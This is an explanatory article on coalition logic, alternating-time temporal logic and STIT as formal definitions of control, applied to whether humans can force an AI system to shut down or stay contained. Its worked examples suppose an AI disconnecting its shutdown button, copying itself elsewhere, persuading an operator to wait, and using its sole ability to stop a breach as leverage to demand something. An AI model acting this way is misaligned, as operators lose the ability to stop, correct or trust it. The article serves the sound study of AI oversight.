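# What agents can enforce: coalition logic, alternating-time temporal logic and STIT as definitions of control

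## Games, coalitions and what it means to enforce an outcome

Coalition logic, alternating-time temporal logic and STIT are formal languages for stating what agents have the power to bring about. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a state or a computer program. The three logics share the idea that controlling an outcome means having a course of action that guarantees it, whatever everyone else does. Coalition logic applies this idea to a single step in which all agents act at once. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends it to outcomes that a group can reach eventually or maintain indefinitely. STIT, short for "seeing to it that", concerns what an agent's actual choice guarantees. Applied to artificial intelligence, the three logics can be used to state exactly which outcomes people can still force if an AI system does not do what they want.

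The logics come from separate fields. Coalition logic grew out of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), Moulin and Peleg introduced the effectivity function in 1982 to study voting in committees. This function is a table that lists, for each group of voters, the sets of outcomes to which the group can restrict the result. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, turned the notion into a logical language, and Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, gave a complete set of axioms for it. In his thesis, *Logic for Social Software* (2001), he explains that he wanted to prove things about voting procedures and cake-cutting schemes much as computer scientists prove that a program is correct.

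ATL comes from verification, the branch of computer science concerned with checking hardware and software against a specification. Earlier temporal logics suited closed systems, whose own state completely determines their behaviour. Most components are open, meaning that their behaviour also depends on an environment they do not control. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman therefore treated a component and its environment as players in a game in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. They presented the logic at a conference in 1997 and published the full account in 2002.

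STIT belongs to the philosophy of action. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traced it to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. Kanger used the words "sees to it that" in a formula about obligation in 1957. According to Belnap, Chellas was the first to give such a phrase an explicit semantics, in 1969, and Belnap and Perloff developed the modern theory from 1988. Belnap objected that the dominant view, which treats actions as a kind of event, could analyse simple sentences such as "Jones buttered the toast" but gave no account of "Jones refrained from buttering the toast". Sentences of the second sort are common in law and ethics.

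### Game forms

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) defines a game form as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes", where utilities are numbers that measure how much a player values each outcome. A game form consists of a set of agents, a non-empty set of actions for each agent, a set of outcomes, and an outcome function. The outcome function assigns one outcome to every joint action, which is a choice of one action for each agent. The agents choose simultaneously, so none of them sees the others' choices first. To model a process with many steps, Pauly attaches a game form to every state of the world and uses states as the outcomes, so that each round of play leads to the next.

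A game form describes what agents can bring about but leaves out their preferences, so it isn't enough to predict what they will do, as Pauly (2001) grants in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*. It can still be used to study power, which Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, defines as the capacity to bring about or preclude outcomes, alone or with others. Miller recommends game forms over games for representing constitutions and electoral systems. The case for using them with an AI system is similar, because we can work out what the system cannot prevent without knowing what it is aiming at, or whether it has aims at all. A drawback is that the analysis also includes powers that people would never agree among themselves to use.

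The modeller also has to decide how finely to describe the outcomes. A vote on a border scheme can have two outcomes, yes and no, or one for each record of who voted which way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither description is right or wrong in advance, and the choice depends on what one wants to study. The choice matters a good deal for shutdown, because a group may be able to guarantee the outcome "the program has stopped" but not the outcome "the program has stopped and no copy of it is running elsewhere".

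### Coalitions and guarantees

A coalition is any set of agents considered as acting together. It may be empty, have a single member, or contain every agent. Its members need no treaty or common purpose, and they count as a coalition even if they could not agree on a plan in practice.

In the Council of the European Economic Community, for example, the Treaty of Rome gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes to pass. France, Germany and Italy had 12 between them, so as a coalition they could adopt such a proposal whatever the other three did. No country could adopt a proposal alone, and none could block one alone, because the other five always had at least 13 votes.

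A coalition can enforce (equivalently, force or guarantee) a statement φ about the outcome if it has a joint action after which φ holds, whatever actions the remaining agents take. The same joint action must work against every combination of actions by the others. It is not enough for the coalition to have a successful reply to each combination if those replies differ.

The claim that a coalition can enforce φ is stronger than "φ might happen" and weaker than "φ will happen". Alur and colleagues distinguish between asking whether every possible run of a system satisfies φ, whether some run does, and whether the system can make its own choices so that φ holds whatever the environment chooses. They illustrate the difference between the last two with the memory of a machine with several processors. To guard against deadlock, engineers had specified that it must always be possible for a given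 processor to eventually read and write a memory cell. A machine can meet that requirement even if the processor gets access only when all the others cooperate, but the engineers wanted the processor to have a way of getting access no matter what the others did. Alur and colleagues call the weaker property "collaborative possibility" and the stronger one "adversarial possibility".

"Might" and "will" are the two extreme cases of "can guarantee". An outcome might happen exactly when all the agents together can force it. It will happen, whatever the agents do, exactly when the empty coalition can force it, because that coalition has no choices to make. Claims about the power of particular people or machines fall between these extremes.

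What a coalition can guarantee is also different from what it does. A coalition may be able to ensure φ without ever doing so, and φ may hold now even though the coalition cannot keep it true. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) gives the example of a locked door, which makes a person unable to enter, not merely unwilling. If an AI system has never resisted being switched off, that is evidence about how it behaves, but it does not establish that its operators could switch it off if it did resist.

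### A shutdown game

This example has two humans, H1 and H2, and an AI, A. The world is in one of three states. In *run*, the AI is running and a shutdown button works. In *cut*, the AI is running but the button is disconnected. In *off*, the AI has stopped. In *run*, each human chooses *press* or *wait*, and the AI chooses *work* or *disconnect*, all at the same time. If both humans press, the next state is *off*, whatever the AI does. Otherwise, *work* leads back to *run* and *disconnect* leads to *cut*. Once the world is in *cut* or *off*, it stays there whatever anyone does.

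The state *run* has eight joint actions. Miller's way of displaying power is to give a coalition the rows of a table and everyone else the columns. For the two humans together, the table looks like this:

| H1 and H2 | A works | A disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| press, press | off | off |
| press, wait | run | cut |
| wait, press | run | cut |
| wait, wait | run | cut |

A coalition can force an outcome when at least one of its rows contains that outcome and nothing else. The first row contains only *off*, so H1 and H2 together can force *off*. The same eight joint actions, arranged for H1 alone, give two rows:

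| H1 | H2 presses, A works | H2 presses, A disconnects | H2 waits, A works | H2 waits, A disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | off | off | run | cut |
| wait | run | cut | run | cut |

Neither row contains only *off*, so H1 alone cannot force it. If H1 presses but H2 waits, the AI keeps running, with or without a working button. If H1 waits, *off* is impossible. The humans have symmetric roles in the game, so H2 alone cannot force *off* either. Wang proves that a group can have a power its members individually lack. The proof uses a two-agent game with the same structure, in which an outcome results only if both agents choose one particular action.

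The example makes assumptions that real shutdown arrangements may not satisfy. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) reports an argument by Li and Ju that the standard models rest on three assumptions, each of which can fail. The first is that every agent always has an available action. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the players have no actions left once somebody wins. The assumption is harmless in the example because we can give the agents idle actions in *off* and *cut* that change nothing.

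The second assumption, independence of agents, is that any actions available to different agents at the same moment can be performed together. Li and Ju's counterexample is a room with two people and one chair, where either person can sit but both cannot. Independence would also fail if an AI could lock H2 out of the control room just as H2 reached for the button. A modeller could restore independence by redescribing *press* as *try to press*, but then the table would need a new column for the lock, and the first row would no longer contain only *off*, so the humans would lose their guarantee. The third assumption is that a joint action fixes a single next state. A button that works only intermittently violates it.

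### Modal operators and notation

"The AI is off" is true in one state of the game and false in the other two. "H1 and H2 can force the AI to be off" is true in *run*, even though the AI is on in that state. A phrase such as "H1 and H2 can force it to be the case that" is a modal operator. Like "not", it turns one sentence into another. Unlike with "not", knowing whether the original sentence is true in the current state is not enough to evaluate the new one, because its truth depends on what holds in other states that the agents' choices could lead to.

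Coalition logic's notation for this operator is ⟨C⟩, where C names a coalition. In *run*, ⟨H⟩off is true, where H is the coalition of both humans. In *cut* it is false, because no joint action leads out of *cut*. In *off* it is true again, but only because the AI stays off whatever anyone does. For the same reason, ⟨C⟩off is true there for every coalition C, including the empty one. A coalition can therefore guarantee an outcome, in this sense, without making any difference to it. Some versions of STIT also require that it make a difference.

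Applying an operator to a sentence gives another sentence, so operators can be nested to describe power over other agents' power. With ¬ for "not", the formula ⟨{A, H1}⟩¬⟨H⟩off means that the AI and H1 together can bring about a state in which the two humans can no longer force shutdown. It is true in *run* because if H1 waits and A disconnects, the next state is *cut*. The formula ⟨A⟩¬⟨H⟩off means that the AI can bring about such a state alone. It is false in *run* because both humans may press as the AI acts.

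To enforce an outcome that takes more than one step, an agent needs a strategy, which is a rule that fixes its action in each state or after each history of play. An AI system's policy is the strategy it actually follows. The double brackets in ATL quantify over strategies. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ means that the humans H have a strategy that succeeds whatever the AI system A does, so it assumes nothing about A's policy.

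| Notation | Reading |
|---|---|
| N, H, A | all agents; the humans H1 and H2; the AI |
| ⟨C⟩φ | coalition C can force φ in the next step |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ | C has a strategy that guarantees φ in the next state |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ | C has a strategy that guarantees φ eventually |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ | C has a strategy that guarantees φ always |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ) | C has a strategy that guarantees φ until ψ holds, and that ψ does come to hold |
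| [i]φ | agent i, by its present choice, sees to it that φ |
| □φ, ◇φ | φ is settled whatever anyone now chooses; φ can still come about |
| ⊗_i φ | it ought to be the case, for agent i, that φ |

The original papers use different notation. Pauly first used angle brackets for coalitional power and later changed to square ones, so his 2002 [C]φ is the table's ⟨C⟩φ and is unrelated to the STIT operator [i]φ.

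The question about humans and an AI is which outcomes φ the humans can enforce, meaning that ⟨H⟩φ, or a longer-term version of it, is true in the present state. The answer can change from one round to the next. If H2 waits once while A disconnects, ⟨H⟩off becomes false, and the humans can do nothing later to make it true again.

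## Coalition logic: what a group can force in one step

The simplest logics of action list the states each agent can bring about. Pauly objected that this approach treats each agent in isolation. If one agent can bring about one state and another agent a different one, the lists don't determine what happens when both act at once. Coalition logic therefore starts from the whole game form at each state and has an operator for every coalition, not just for every individual.

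### Language and truth condition

Formulas start from atomic sentences such as *off*, each true in some states and false in others. "Not", "and" and the operators ⟨C⟩ build longer formulas from these, and "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations. The symbol ⊤ stands for a sentence true in every state, and ⊥ for one false in every state.

Each state has its own effectivity function E. A set of states belongs to E(C) exactly when coalition C can force the next state to be in that set. The formula ⟨C⟩φ is true in a state exactly when the set of all states where φ is true belongs to that state's E(C).

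If the effectivity function comes from a game form, E(C) contains exactly the sets that C can force in the sense already defined, which is known as alpha-effectivity. (Under the weaker notion of beta-effectivity, C may answer different actions of the others with different actions of its own.) In the state *run* of the shutdown game, the coalitions have these powers:

| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force |
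|---|---|
| nobody (∅) | {run, cut, off} |
| H1 alone, or H2 alone | {run, cut} |
| A alone | {run, off} and {cut, off} |
| H1 and H2 | {off} and {run, cut} |
| A and one human | {run} and {cut} |
| all three (N) | {run}, {cut} and {off} |

Each coalition can also force any set that contains one of the sets in its row. The sentence *off* is true only in the state *off*. The sentence ⟨H⟩off is true because {off} appears in the row for H1 and H2. The sentence ⟨A⟩off is false because the smallest sets the AI can force are {run, off} and {cut, off}.

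### The playability conditions

Pauly calls an effectivity function playable if it meets five conditions, which are supposed to capture the powers that coalitions have in any single-step game.

*Liveness* means that no coalition can force the empty set. If a coalition C could force it, C would have an action that left the world with no next state, and ⟨C⟩⊥ would be true. In the shutdown game, each of the eight joint actions leads to a next state, so liveness holds. According to *Value Coalition Logic* (2026), liveness holds whenever every agent has at least one action and the outcome function assigns an outcome to every joint action.

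*Safety* means that every coalition can force the set of all states. This condition is weak, since a coalition fails it only if it has no action to take. In the shutdown game, even the empty coalition meets it, because the next state must be *run*, *cut* or *off*. Pauly's thesis makes an exception for games that are already over, where the winners count as able to force every set of states, including the empty set, and the losers as able to force none. The shutdown game doesn't need this exception because the agents have idle actions in *cut* and *off*.

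*Outcome monotonicity* means that a coalition that can force X can also force every set that contains X. H1 and H2 can force {off}, so they can also force {off, cut}, even though they cannot reach *cut* without the AI's help. A coalition that forces a set therefore excludes every outcome outside it, but may have no control over which member of the set comes about. So guarantees that contain an "or" deserve suspicion. If operators can force "the AI has stopped or has copied itself elsewhere", the AI may determine which of the two happens.

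*Superadditivity* is the condition that if C can force X, D can force Y, and C and D have no members in common, then C and D together can force the states that X and Y share. In the shutdown game, H1 can force {run, cut} by waiting and the AI can force {cut, off} by disconnecting the button, so together they can force {cut}. The condition depends on the agents being independent. *The Lattice of Coalition Logics between MCL and CL* (2026) constructs a model without independence in which one agent can guarantee p and another can guarantee q, but the two together cannot guarantee both.

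Superadditivity gives only a minimum for what a coalition can force. From the separate powers of H1 and H2, we can derive that together they can force {run, cut}, but not that they can force {off}. Pauly proves that individual powers do not in general determine group powers, using two two-player games that we can read as switches. One switch stops a machine if both players turn their keys, and the other does nothing. In both games, the only thing each player can force alone is that the machine keeps running. An audit of individual powers alone therefore could not distinguish a working two-key switch from a broken one.

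*N-maximality* is the condition that N, the set of all agents, can force X whenever the failure of X is not inevitable. In the state *run*, none of the three next states is excluded in advance, and the three agents can jointly produce each of them. The condition rules out chance. If the button worked only intermittently, shutdown would be possible even though no joint action guaranteed it. A modeller can restore N-maximality by adding an agent that stands for chance, but chance is then one of "the others", so H1 and H2 lose their guarantee.

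Safety, superadditivity and N-maximality thus rest on the three assumptions that Li and Ju question. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) calls these assumptions seriality, independence and determinism, and does without them.

### What follows from the conditions

A coalition can force anything that a smaller coalition within it can force. Suppose that C can force X and that D contains C. Let R be the members of D who are not in C. By safety, R can force the set of all states. C and R have no members in common and together make up D, so by superadditivity D can force the intersection of X and the set of all states, which is X.

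Pauly mentions an apparent counterexample from RoboCup, a football competition for robots. A team might lose its ability to win if a broken robot joined it and kept blocking the opponents' goal. He adds that a different model may avoid the problem. If the broken robot was on the field all along, it already counted among the others, and the team could guarantee a win only if it could win despite the robot. Similarly, formally adding an unreliable person in a control room to a coalition doesn't reduce what the coalition can force, because its existing guarantees already allowed for that person's mistakes.

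If C can force φ, the remaining agents cannot force not-φ. Let X be the set of states in which φ is true, and suppose for contradiction that C can force X while the remaining agents can force the complement of X. The two coalitions share no members, so by superadditivity N can force the intersection of X and its complement, which is the empty set. This contradicts liveness.

In the shutdown game, H1 and H2 can force *off*, so the AI cannot force *not off*. To prove that an AI cannot block an outcome, it is enough to find one joint action by which people can guarantee that outcome. Finding that action still requires considering everything the AI might do.

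A similar argument shows when agents need to cooperate. Suppose that for each outcome a joint action can produce, some individual can force exactly that outcome alone. Two different people cannot have this power over two different outcomes, because together they could force the empty set. So if there are at least two possible outcomes, a single individual must be able to force any of them. Pauly calls such a game a dictatorship. In any other game, at least one outcome takes more than one agent to guarantee.

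### Abilities that do not combine

Suppose an AI is running in two data centres, east and west. H here consists of one human operator, who has time to cut the power in only one centre. At the same moment, the AI shuts itself down in one of the two centres.

| Operator | AI stops in the east | AI stops in the west |
|---|---|---|
| cuts power in the east | only east has stopped | both have stopped |
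| cuts power in the west | both have stopped | only west has stopped |

The outcomes follow the pattern of the Battle of the Sexes, a textbook game that Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini's *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* uses as an example of a playable effectivity function. The operator can force "east has stopped" and "west has stopped" separately, but cannot force "both have stopped", because neither row contains only that outcome. Both have stopped in two of the four cells, so the operator and the AI can bring it about together. In symbols, ⟨H⟩φ and ⟨H⟩ψ are true while ⟨H⟩(φ ∧ ψ) is false.

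Humans may be able to force each result on a list without being able to force them all together. A safety report might correctly state that the staff can shut an AI down, inspect its records and restore the system it was managing. But each of these may require the same people to do something different in the same ten minutes. Promising all three results requires establishing ⟨H⟩ of the whole conjunction. Checking the abilities in pairs isn't enough, because an operator may be able to cut the power in any two of three data centres but not in all three.

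The opposite inference is valid, since by outcome monotonicity any coalition that can force φ ∧ ψ can force φ and can force ψ. By superadditivity, disjoint coalitions can also combine their abilities. If there were two operators, and one could cut the power in the east and the other in the west, together they could force both centres to stop.

Because of this failure, as Wang notes, coalition logic is not a normal modal logic. Normal modal logics have a distribution axiom, by which ⟨C⟩(φ → ψ) and ⟨C⟩φ would together imply ⟨C⟩ψ. Let φ be "east has stopped" and ψ be "both have stopped". The operator can cut the power in the west, which guarantees that if east has stopped, both have. The operator can instead cut it in the east, which guarantees that east has stopped. But no single action guarantees that both have stopped.

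An agent may also be able to force "A or B" without being able to force either one. In the shutdown game, the AI can force "run or off" by working, but it can force neither *run* nor *off*, since the humans decide between them. Pauly points out that this becomes possible only when there is a second agent, even if no formula mentions that agent.

The game with two data centres also shows that when a coalition cannot force φ, the others may also be unable to force not-φ. The operator cannot make sure that both centres stop, but the AI cannot prevent it, because whichever centre the AI stops in, the operator may cut the power in the other. Pauly's example is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face, the other wins if they differ, and neither can force a win.

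### The representation theorem and its correction

An effectivity function records powers but not the actions by which agents exercise them. Pauly's representation theorem was meant to connect these functions with game forms. He stated that an effectivity function is playable exactly when some game form generates it. If this were right, the designer of an institution could write down a distribution of power, check that it meets the five playability conditions, and know that some set of rules would produce it.

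It is easy to verify that every game form generates a playable function. For the other half of the theorem, Pauly needed a recipe that turns any playable function into a game. In his recipe, each agent submits three things:

- for every coalition to which the agent belongs, a set that this coalition can force according to the function
- a whole number
- a rule that picks one member from any non-empty set

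The agents start as one group. If they have not all submitted the same set for that group, they split into subgroups whose members submitted the same set, and the process repeats within each subgroup until nobody disagrees. Superadditivity and liveness ensure that the sets chosen by the final groups have at least one state in common. The sum of the numbers then determines whose rule picks the next state from the shared states. Any agent can change the sum, so a coalition that leaves somebody out cannot guarantee that one of its members picks the state.

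Pauly then shows that each coalition keeps its powers in the new game. If C could force X, its members can all submit X for C and for every larger coalition. This keeps them in the same group, so the next state lies in X.

Goranko and colleagues found that this step fails for the empty coalition, which has no members to submit anything. Even if the function makes X inevitable, the recipe lets the agents submit the set of all states and pick a state outside X. The mistake can also give N powers in the game that it lacked in the function.

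Their counterexample has a single agent, a, and the natural numbers as outcomes. The agent can force exactly the infinite sets, and the empty coalition can force exactly the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers. This function is playable. Superadditivity holds, for instance, because removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite set. But the empty coalition can force "not 0", "not 1", "not 2" and so on, which rules out every number as the outcome. No game can work like that, because some number has to result when a acts.

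Goranko and colleagues call a playable function *truly playable* if the sets that the empty coalition can force include a smallest one. Every game has such a set, namely the states that at least one joint action leads to. Equivalently, whenever N can force X, it can force some particular member of X. The counterexample fails this requirement because a can force the outcome to be even but cannot force any particular even number. The corrected theorem is that a game form generates an effectivity function exactly when the function is truly playable. The proof keeps Pauly's construction but restricts the agents to rules that pick states N can force exactly. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) derives the same result from an earlier theorem by Peleg, and *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2011) adds the requirement to the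 definition of a model as a sixth condition.

The correction changes nothing if there are finitely many outcomes. By superadditivity, the overlap of any two sets that the empty coalition can force is also a set it can force. Since there are finitely many such sets, the overlap of all of them is one too, and it is the smallest. The correction therefore doesn't affect the shutdown game. *Beyond Ability* (2026) still gives the theorem in its original form, which is wrong only for infinite sets of outcomes. Because of the error, *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) withdraws a claim about coalition logic that its conference version had based on Pauly's theorem.

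To keep the powers in a function that is playable but not truly playable, Goranko and colleagues add a player, the "decider", who settles which of the remaining states comes about. They prove that every non-empty coalition of the original agents then has exactly the powers it had before.

### The axioms and their limits

Each playability condition corresponds to a principle of the logic:

| Condition | Axiom or rule |
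|---|---|
| liveness | ¬⟨C⟩⊥ |
| safety | ⟨C⟩⊤ |
| outcome monotonicity | from φ → ψ, infer ⟨C⟩φ → ⟨C⟩ψ |
| superadditivity | (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common |
| N-maximality | ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ → ⟨N⟩φ |

Here C ∪ D is the coalition of everyone in C or D. The system also includes all the laws of propositional logic and the rule that φ and φ → ψ together yield ψ. The empty coalition shares no members with any other, so we can take it as D in the superadditivity axiom, which then gives (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨∅⟩ψ) → ⟨C⟩(φ ∧ ψ). So if C can force φ and ψ is inevitable, C can force both together, even though it may be unable to force together two outcomes that it can force separately.

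Pauly proved that the axioms are sound and complete for playable models, meaning that the formulas provable from them are exactly those true in every state of every such model. He used the representation theorem to extend completeness to games, so the counterexample put completeness for games in doubt.

Goranko and colleagues showed that the axioms are still complete for games, because the same formulas are valid in playable and truly playable models. Every truly playable model is playable, so a formula that is true throughout all playable models is true throughout all truly playable ones. Conversely, if a formula is false somewhere in a playable model, it is also false somewhere in a truly playable one. The formula has only finitely many subformulas, so we can merge the states that agree on all of them and suitably adjust the coalitions' powers to get a finite playable model in which the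 formula is still false somewhere. This model is truly playable because playable and truly playable functions coincide on finite sets.

This also means that if a finite list of requirements in coalition logic is consistent with the axioms, some game with finitely many states satisfies it. A designer could ask, for example, whether any rules let two humans together stop an AI while neither can alone.

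Coalition logic cannot distinguish the two classes because their difference involves infinitely many outcomes at once, and the logic's formulas are finite. Infinitely long formulas could express the difference. For each number n, let pₙ be true only if the outcome is n. In the counterexample, agent a can force "p₀ or p₁ or p₂ or …" but cannot force any single pₙ, whereas in a truly playable model N can force such a disjunction only if it can force one of its parts.

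Goranko and colleagues also express the difference in the logic by adding an operator ⟨O⟩, where ⟨O⟩φ means that φ is true in some state that N can force exactly. The formula ⟨N⟩φ ↔ ⟨O⟩φ, in which ↔ means "if and only if", holds for every φ in truly playable models and fails for some φ in the others. The extended logic still has a finite set of axiom schemes, and a program can decide whether any given formula in it is satisfiable.

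## Sorting outcomes by who can force, block or only jointly reach them

A coalition that cannot force an outcome may still be able to block it, which means forcing its negation. In the state *run*, H1 cannot force *off* alone but can block it by waiting. The AI can neither force *off* nor block it. The formula ¬⟨C⟩off is true of both, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that can block *off* from one that can't.

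Wang at first treated inability as simply the negation of ability. The sequel, *Beyond Ability*, distinguishes the two by whether each coalition C can force a proposition φ and whether it can force ¬φ.

### Four positions

The answers give four positions, each with a name and an example:

| C can force φ | C can force ¬φ | Position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Full Control | a dictator who decides whether φ holds |
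| yes | no | Positive Determination | one of several monitors who can each trigger an emergency shutdown (φ: a shutdown occurs) |
| no | yes | Adverse Determination | one member of a board that acts only by unanimous consent (φ: the motion passes) |
| no | no | Full Inability | one player in matching pennies (φ: the coins match) |

The monitor can trigger a shutdown but cannot guarantee that none occurs, because a colleague may trigger one. The board member can block the motion but needs everyone else's consent to pass it. In a table where C chooses the row, Full Inability means that every row has at least one outcome where φ is true and at least one where it is false.

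A coalition keeps its powers when it gains a member, so adding members can move it from Full Inability to any other position, or from a one-sided position to Full Control, but never back. The AI alone can neither force nor block *off* (Full Inability), but the AI and H1 together can block it. So a finding that an AI has no power over its shutdown doesn't cover cases where it persuades an operator to wait.

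The classification can still be used when φ is somewhat vague. Suppose humans have Full Control over "the program has stopped" and over the narrower "the program has stopped and no copy is running anywhere". Then they have Full Control over every definition of shutdown in between, because an action that forces the narrow outcome also forces the intermediate one, and an action that blocks the wide outcome also blocks the intermediate one. *Beyond Ability* proves the corresponding result for all four positions, so checking the widest and narrowest definitions is enough whenever the coalition holds the same position on both.

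Full Control is more demanding than the ability defined in *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014), which a coalition has if it could bring about the result while the rest of the world stayed as it is. By that weaker standard, each player in matching pennies can make the coins match or differ, since turning over one coin always changes the result. But neither can force either result, because the other player may also turn their coin. The weaker standard would mislead people testing a shutdown arrangement, because in a drill where H2 always presses, H1 seems to decide alone whether the AI stops.

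### The same positions in voting

Voting theory has older names for some of these positions. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, study games in which every coalition is either winning or losing and a winning coalition stays winning when it grows. If a proposal passes exactly when the people who vote yes form a winning coalition, then C can force it through if C is winning and can block it if the remaining voters are losing. A losing coalition whose complement also loses is called *blocking*, which corresponds to Adverse Determination. A *vetoer* belongs to every winning coalition, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council does. A *passer* makes any coalition winning by joining it. A voter who is both a vetoer and a passer is a dictator.

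A coalition too small to force an outcome may still be able to block it. In the Council of the European Economic Community, adopting a Commission proposal took 12 of the 17 votes. France and Germany had eight between them, so if both voted no, at most nine votes remained and the proposal failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy overlooks this when it assigns no power at all to coalitions with fewer than 12 votes. That is correct for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had only five votes between them, but not for France and Germany.

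Full Inability also differs from irrelevance. Belgium and Luxembourg were each fully unable to decide a Commission proposal alone. Belgium could still matter, because France could not block a proposal alone but could do so with Belgium. Luxembourg could never matter, because all the other countries had an even number of votes, so its single vote could not raise a total from below 12 to 12. Voting theorists call such a member a dummy. *Beyond Ability* acknowledges this difference, yet its closing discussion suggests that a fully unable coalition is strategically irrelevant to the outcome and therefore not responsible for it. Matching pennies is a counterexample to the irrelevance claim, since each player's choice decides who wins once the other's is fixed.

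### Nine joint positions

With four positions for the humans and four for the AI, there are sixteen conceivable pairs. Playability rules out seven of them, because when one side can force a result, the other cannot force its negation. Humans with Full Control therefore leave the AI fully unable. If the humans can force only φ, the AI may also be able to force φ, or it may be able to force neither result, which makes two possibilities. There are two more if the humans can force only ¬φ. If they can force neither, the AI may be in any of the four positions. That makes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 pairs:

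| Humans can force | AI can force both | AI can force only φ | AI can force only ¬φ | AI can force neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | impossible | impossible | impossible | humans decide |
| only φ | impossible | either side can force φ | impossible | only humans can force φ |
| only ¬φ | impossible | impossible | either side can block φ | only humans can block φ |
| neither | AI decides | only AI can force φ | only AI can block φ | either result takes both sides |

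When both sides can force φ, φ may already be settled, as *off* is once the AI has stopped, or it may still be avoidable. For example, two monitors may each be able to force a shutdown, yet none occurs if both stay idle. We can tell the cases apart by checking whether the empty coalition can force φ. If it can, φ is settled. Otherwise, by N-maximality, all the agents together can force ¬φ.

When neither side can force φ or ¬φ, the two together can reach either result. Since the humans cannot force φ, for each of their actions the AI has some reply that makes φ false, so at least one joint action makes φ false. Since they cannot force ¬φ, at least one joint action makes φ true. In the earlier example of two data centres, the operator and the AI are in this position for "both centres have stopped". They may reach that outcome by accident, if each stops a different centre.

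The argument used only the humans' inability. So if any coalition is fully unable with respect to φ, both results must still be possible.

In some games, whenever one side cannot force φ, the other can force ¬φ. *Beyond Ability* calls this property α-duality. In these games, only four of the nine pairs are possible: the humans decide, the AI decides, either side can force φ, or either side can block it. Votes between yes and no have this property, because if a coalition is too weak to pass a proposal, its opponents can vote the proposal down. The shutdown game also has it, but matching pennies and the game with two data centres do not.

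### The shutdown game, sorted

In the state *run*, the humans and the AI have these powers over the next state:

| Next state | Humans can force it | Humans can block it | AI can force it | AI can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | yes | yes | no | no |
| cut | no | yes | no | yes |
| run | no | yes | no | yes |

The humans have Full Control over *off*, and the AI is fully unable with respect to it.

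Either side can block *cut*, and neither can force it. The AI blocks it by working. The humans can block it only by both pressing, which also stops the AI. The AI cannot force the button to be disconnected, but this is weak reassurance because it holds only because both humans might press at the same moment. Wang warns more generally that a system that cannot force harm may still take part in a joint action that results in harm.

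Either side can also block *run*, in which the AI goes on working with the button intact. The humans can do this by both pressing and the AI by disconnecting the button, but neither side can force *run*. The humans can guarantee that the AI stops or that it keeps running, but if they let it run, the AI determines whether the button survives. So people may have full control over whether a machine stops but be unable to guarantee even one more round of safe use, because letting it work risks losing the power to stop it.

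With one human's help, the AI gains Full Control over both *run* and *cut*, because that human can wait while the AI chooses between working and disconnecting. The other human is then fully unable with respect to either state.

### Should containment require Full Inability?

*Beyond Ability* proposes Full Inability as a standard for containing AI systems. An AI in a sandbox, a closed computing environment for running untrusted software, should be unable to force either a breach or the absence of one. According to the proposal, preventing the AI from forcing a breach may not be enough, because it could use the ability to force the absence of a breach as leverage.

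One-sided power can give leverage. Suppose hackers are attacking a company's network and only an AI can react fast enough to keep them out. The AI cannot force a breach, since the hackers may give up, but it can prevent one. The company has no other way to protect itself, so the AI could demand something in return for keeping the hackers out.

The last condition matters because an AI's ability to prevent a breach gives it little leverage over people who can prevent the breach themselves. *A theory on power in networks* (2015) takes up the underlying argument, which the sociologist Richard Emerson made in 1962, that power belongs to a relation between people and not to a person alone. One party's dependence on another varies with its alternatives outside the relation. If A and C can each deal only with B, both depend on B. If C can also turn to D, B has less power. Likewise, the AI's leverage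 depends on the humans' position as well as its own, whereas Full Inability is a condition on the AI alone.

Awkwardly, the proposal also excludes any sandbox that is impossible to breach, because Full Inability implies that a breach and no breach are both possible. An AI that could cause a breach only by trying to isn't fully unable either, since it can guarantee that there is none by not trying. To make it fully unable, the designer would have to ensure that a breach might occur however well the AI behaved.

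Four simple designs show how the standard sorts sandboxes. Let a breach mean that data leave the sandbox without authorisation.

- *Sealed:* there is no connection to the outside, so no data can leave.
- *Gated:* data leave only if the operators open a gate and the AI sends something through it.
- *Manual:* data leave exactly when an operator carries them out, whatever the AI does.
- *Two exits:* the AI must send its output through one of two exits, and the operators can guard only one. A breach occurs if the AI picks the unguarded exit.

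| Sandbox | Operators can force | AI can force | AI fully unable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sealed | no breach | no breach | no |
| gated | no breach | no breach | no |
| manual | either result | neither result | yes |
| two exits | neither result | neither result | yes |

The sealed sandbox fails the test although nothing can leave it, while the sandbox with two exits passes although its operators can only guess which exit to guard. *Beyond Ability* acknowledges that Full Inability doesn't guarantee safety, and recommends combining it with requirements on what trusted supervisors can enforce. Requiring that the operators can prevent a breach would exclude the design with two exits. But the combined standard would still reject the sealed and gated sandboxes, where the AI can prevent a breach but has no leverage over the operators, because they don't need its help to prevent one.

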